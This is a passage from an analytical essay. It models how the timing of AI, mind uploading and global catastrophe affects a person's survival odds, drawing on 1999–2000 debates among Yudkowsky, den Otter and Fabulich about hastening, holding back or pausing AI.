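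Finally, *n* should include a person's own risk of dying from ordinary causes. For an 80-year-old with a 6% yearly risk of dying, *n* rises from 2% to 8%. With *s* at 50% and *b* at 30%, hastening AI then gains 0.18 points instead of losing 0.01. An elderly person might want faster AI even if they believe uploading would be safer.

### Unequal costs and linked arrivals

The comparison so far has been between equal changes in rate, which may not cost the same. With the 1999 waits and *s* at 50%, hastening uploading is worth about 2.9 times as much as hastening AI. If the same money would have added three times as much to AI's rate, den Otter should have spent it on AI. Yudkowsky thought AI was much cheaper to pursue and easier to hide. He told den Otter that if opponents of technology turned violent, they would do more damage to uploading, because an uploading project is harder to run through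 encrypted messages.

Cost can't reverse Yudkowsky's own choice. With *s* at 0.1%, faster uploading lowers a person's chance of survival, so it would be a bad idea even if it were free.

The three arrivals also affect one another. AI already traces neurons and writes simulation software, so better AI brings uploading closer. Suppose AI is five years away on average, *s* is 50% and *b* is only 10%. Hastening AI would be harmful if it had no effect on uploading, but beneficial if every point added to AI's rate also added more than about an eighth of a point to uploading's. This argument supports better research tools more than strong AI, because a company can improve brain-mapping software without building a machine that redesigns itself.

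An assembler would hasten both uploading and catastrophe. With the 1999 waits, *s* at 50% and *b* at 30%, it would have helped den Otter if it added equally to both rates, but harmed him if it added twice as much to the rate of catastrophe as to the rate of uploading. Yudkowsky expected the danger to grow faster, because machines that could communicate with neurons would have to be considerably more advanced than those needed for a war.

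### One person's influence

Most people can barely change these rates. Suppose a donor shortens the average 30-year wait for uploading by one week, which would be impressive for a private individual. With *s* at 50% and *b* at 30%, this raises the donor's own chance of survival by about 1 in 60,000. A healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1% yearly risk of dying has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of dying in any six-day period.

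A selfish person can probably do much better by looking after themselves. The 30-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within 20 years, so a preservation arrangement with a 16% chance of success would add about 0.8 percentage points, nearly 500 times as much as the week. The 16% is partly invented, but even a tenth of it would add nearly 50 times as much as the week.

This weakens the case for either strategy as a purely selfish project. It matters much less to altruists, who can count the same small change for billions of people, provided it helps those people too. It also matters less to the head of an AI company or a government, whose decisions may change *a* or *b* noticeably. Den Otter had a point when he told Yudkowsky that AI researchers influence the odds disproportionately, but very few of the people who might read his advice have that influence.

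### Backing both

Dan Fabulich, another list member, answered "Both!" to Yudkowsky on 13 March 2000. He proposed getting into space as fast as possible while working equally fast on the seed AI. He argued that space was "comparatively boring and safe", that people there could work on the AI by radio, and that the two projects needed completely different specialists. He admitted that escape would be little help against a hostile AI, but said it would protect people from many other dangers.

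His proposal fits the model well because a space colony lowers *n*, which helps everyone with any chance of survival, whatever they think of AI or uploads. In the 1999 case, each percentage point cut from the yearly rate of catastrophe adds 0.79 points to the chance of survival on Yudkowsky's figures and 1.46 on den Otter's. The two men could have supported that work together, though they would still have had to decide what to do with everybody else.

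The formulas favour a small donor putting everything into the most valuable action, because a small gift doesn't change the values of the alternatives. Uncertainty about *s* and *b* isn't in itself a reason to split the gift, because the donor can use the average of their estimates. A large organisation has more reason to divide its money, because the tenth million dollars given to a small field may achieve less than the first, and a brain surgeon can't easily become an alignment researcher.

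Den Otter proposed another kind of mixture, with a temporary Sysop as a last resort. He told Yudkowsky to go ahead with his research but to hold back the final steps until an emergency required them.

Suppose developers have a strong AI ready and can prevent anyone else from launching one. If a fraction *w* of catastrophes gives enough warning to launch it, the chance of surviving by waiting is (*us* + *nwb*) / (*u* + *n*). The chance of surviving by launching immediately is *b*. With *s* at 50% and *b* at 30%, waiting was better in the 1999 case only if at least 74% of catastrophes gave enough warning. With the newer waits, waiting gives a 31% chance of survival even if no catastrophe gives enough warning.

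Yudkowsky doubted that the emergency plan would work. A surprise attack might destroy den Otter's headquarters before anyone could react, or untested software might fail while the missiles were on their way. Governments might also ban self-improving AI before it was ready, or den Otter could be hit by a truck in the meantime. With the newer figures and no warning, an ordinary risk of death above about 0.2% a year removes the advantage of waiting.

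Stopping everyone else from building AI is harder. A company with a lead of a few months can't hold AI in reserve for what would be an average wait of 19 years. Den Otter's compromise therefore requires an enforced halt to AI development as well as a careful developer.

### Delaying the rival

Slowing AI helps a person when *b* is less than *V*. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler test:

*b* < *us* / (*u* + *n*)

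The right-hand side is the person's chance of survival if AI never arrives. Delay helps if that chance is higher than the one AI offers.

| | AI worth slowing if *s* = 0.1% | AI worth slowing if *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 waits | *b* below 0.03% | *b* below 14% |
| AI close, catastrophe distant | *b* below 0.06% | *b* below 31% |

Den Otter's plan to hold back AI for 20 years looks poor by this test. Even with his highest figure for *s*, delay would have helped him only if *b* was near the bottom of the range he accepted. On the 1999 figures, Yudkowsky was right to object that delay left too much time for a catastrophe.

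Den Otter's best reply was that the catastrophe might be further off. He told Yudkowsky early in 2000 that it could take years or even decades before anyone used nanoweapons in a full-scale war, and that work on enhancing the brain might overtake both AI and nanotechnology "if given proper attention". If the average wait for catastrophe had been 20 years longer, the limit for *b* would have risen from 14% to 23%. Nanotechnology has progressed slowly since then, which makes his reply stronger.

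It also makes Yudkowsky's change of policy easier to understand. With *b* at 1% and the newer waits, slowing AI is the better choice for anyone who puts *s* above 1.6%. If *s* is 30%, stopping AI completely raises the overall chance of survival from about 5% to 19%. His lower estimate of *b* explains most of the change of policy, but a more distant catastrophe also makes waiting less dangerous than it looked in 1999.

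A real slowdown would have side effects. Suppose *s* is 50% and *b* is 10%, and a policy doubles the average wait for AI from 5 years to 10. The chance of survival rises from 14.5% to 17.4%. Any one of the following would cancel the gain:

- The average wait for uploading grows from 30 years to more than 48.
- The average wait for a catastrophe falls from 50 years to less than 20.
- AI's chance of sparing people falls from 10% to below 5.5%.

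A broad ban on advanced computing might take away tools that brain researchers use, while a narrower ban on training more powerful models might not affect them. Anyone who wants AI development halted so that they can upload should therefore care a great deal about what computing the ban covers.

A slowdown might also stop careful developers while careless ones continue. On 5 August 1999 Yudkowsky said he couldn't prevent nanotechnology, only keep the people he could influence from developing it, and they were probably the safest people to have it. An AI ban may have the same effect if careful companies obey it and careless ones go abroad or underground. He also didn't think a "deathmatch among transhumanists" would improve anyone's chances, since attacking rival researchers would drive away possible allies and invite retaliation.

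Bostrom lists other ways a pause could fail. If governments impose one too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Countries might cheat, or fight because they suspect each other of cheating, and enforcement could require a much more oppressive state. A pause would also prolong the danger from existing AI and from threats that better AI could have reduced. Most of these would raise *n* or lower *b*, so an estimate that holds both constant overstates a pause's benefits.

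But a pause can also raise *b*, because safety researchers get more time. If the extra five years in the example raised *b* from 10% to 15%, the chance of survival would be 20.7% instead of 17.4%. That is a larger gain than the delay brings by itself, and it doesn't depend on uploading arriving sooner. Den Otter wanted to slow AI so that uploading could overtake it, but with AI this close, the extra time would help him more if people used it to make AI safe.
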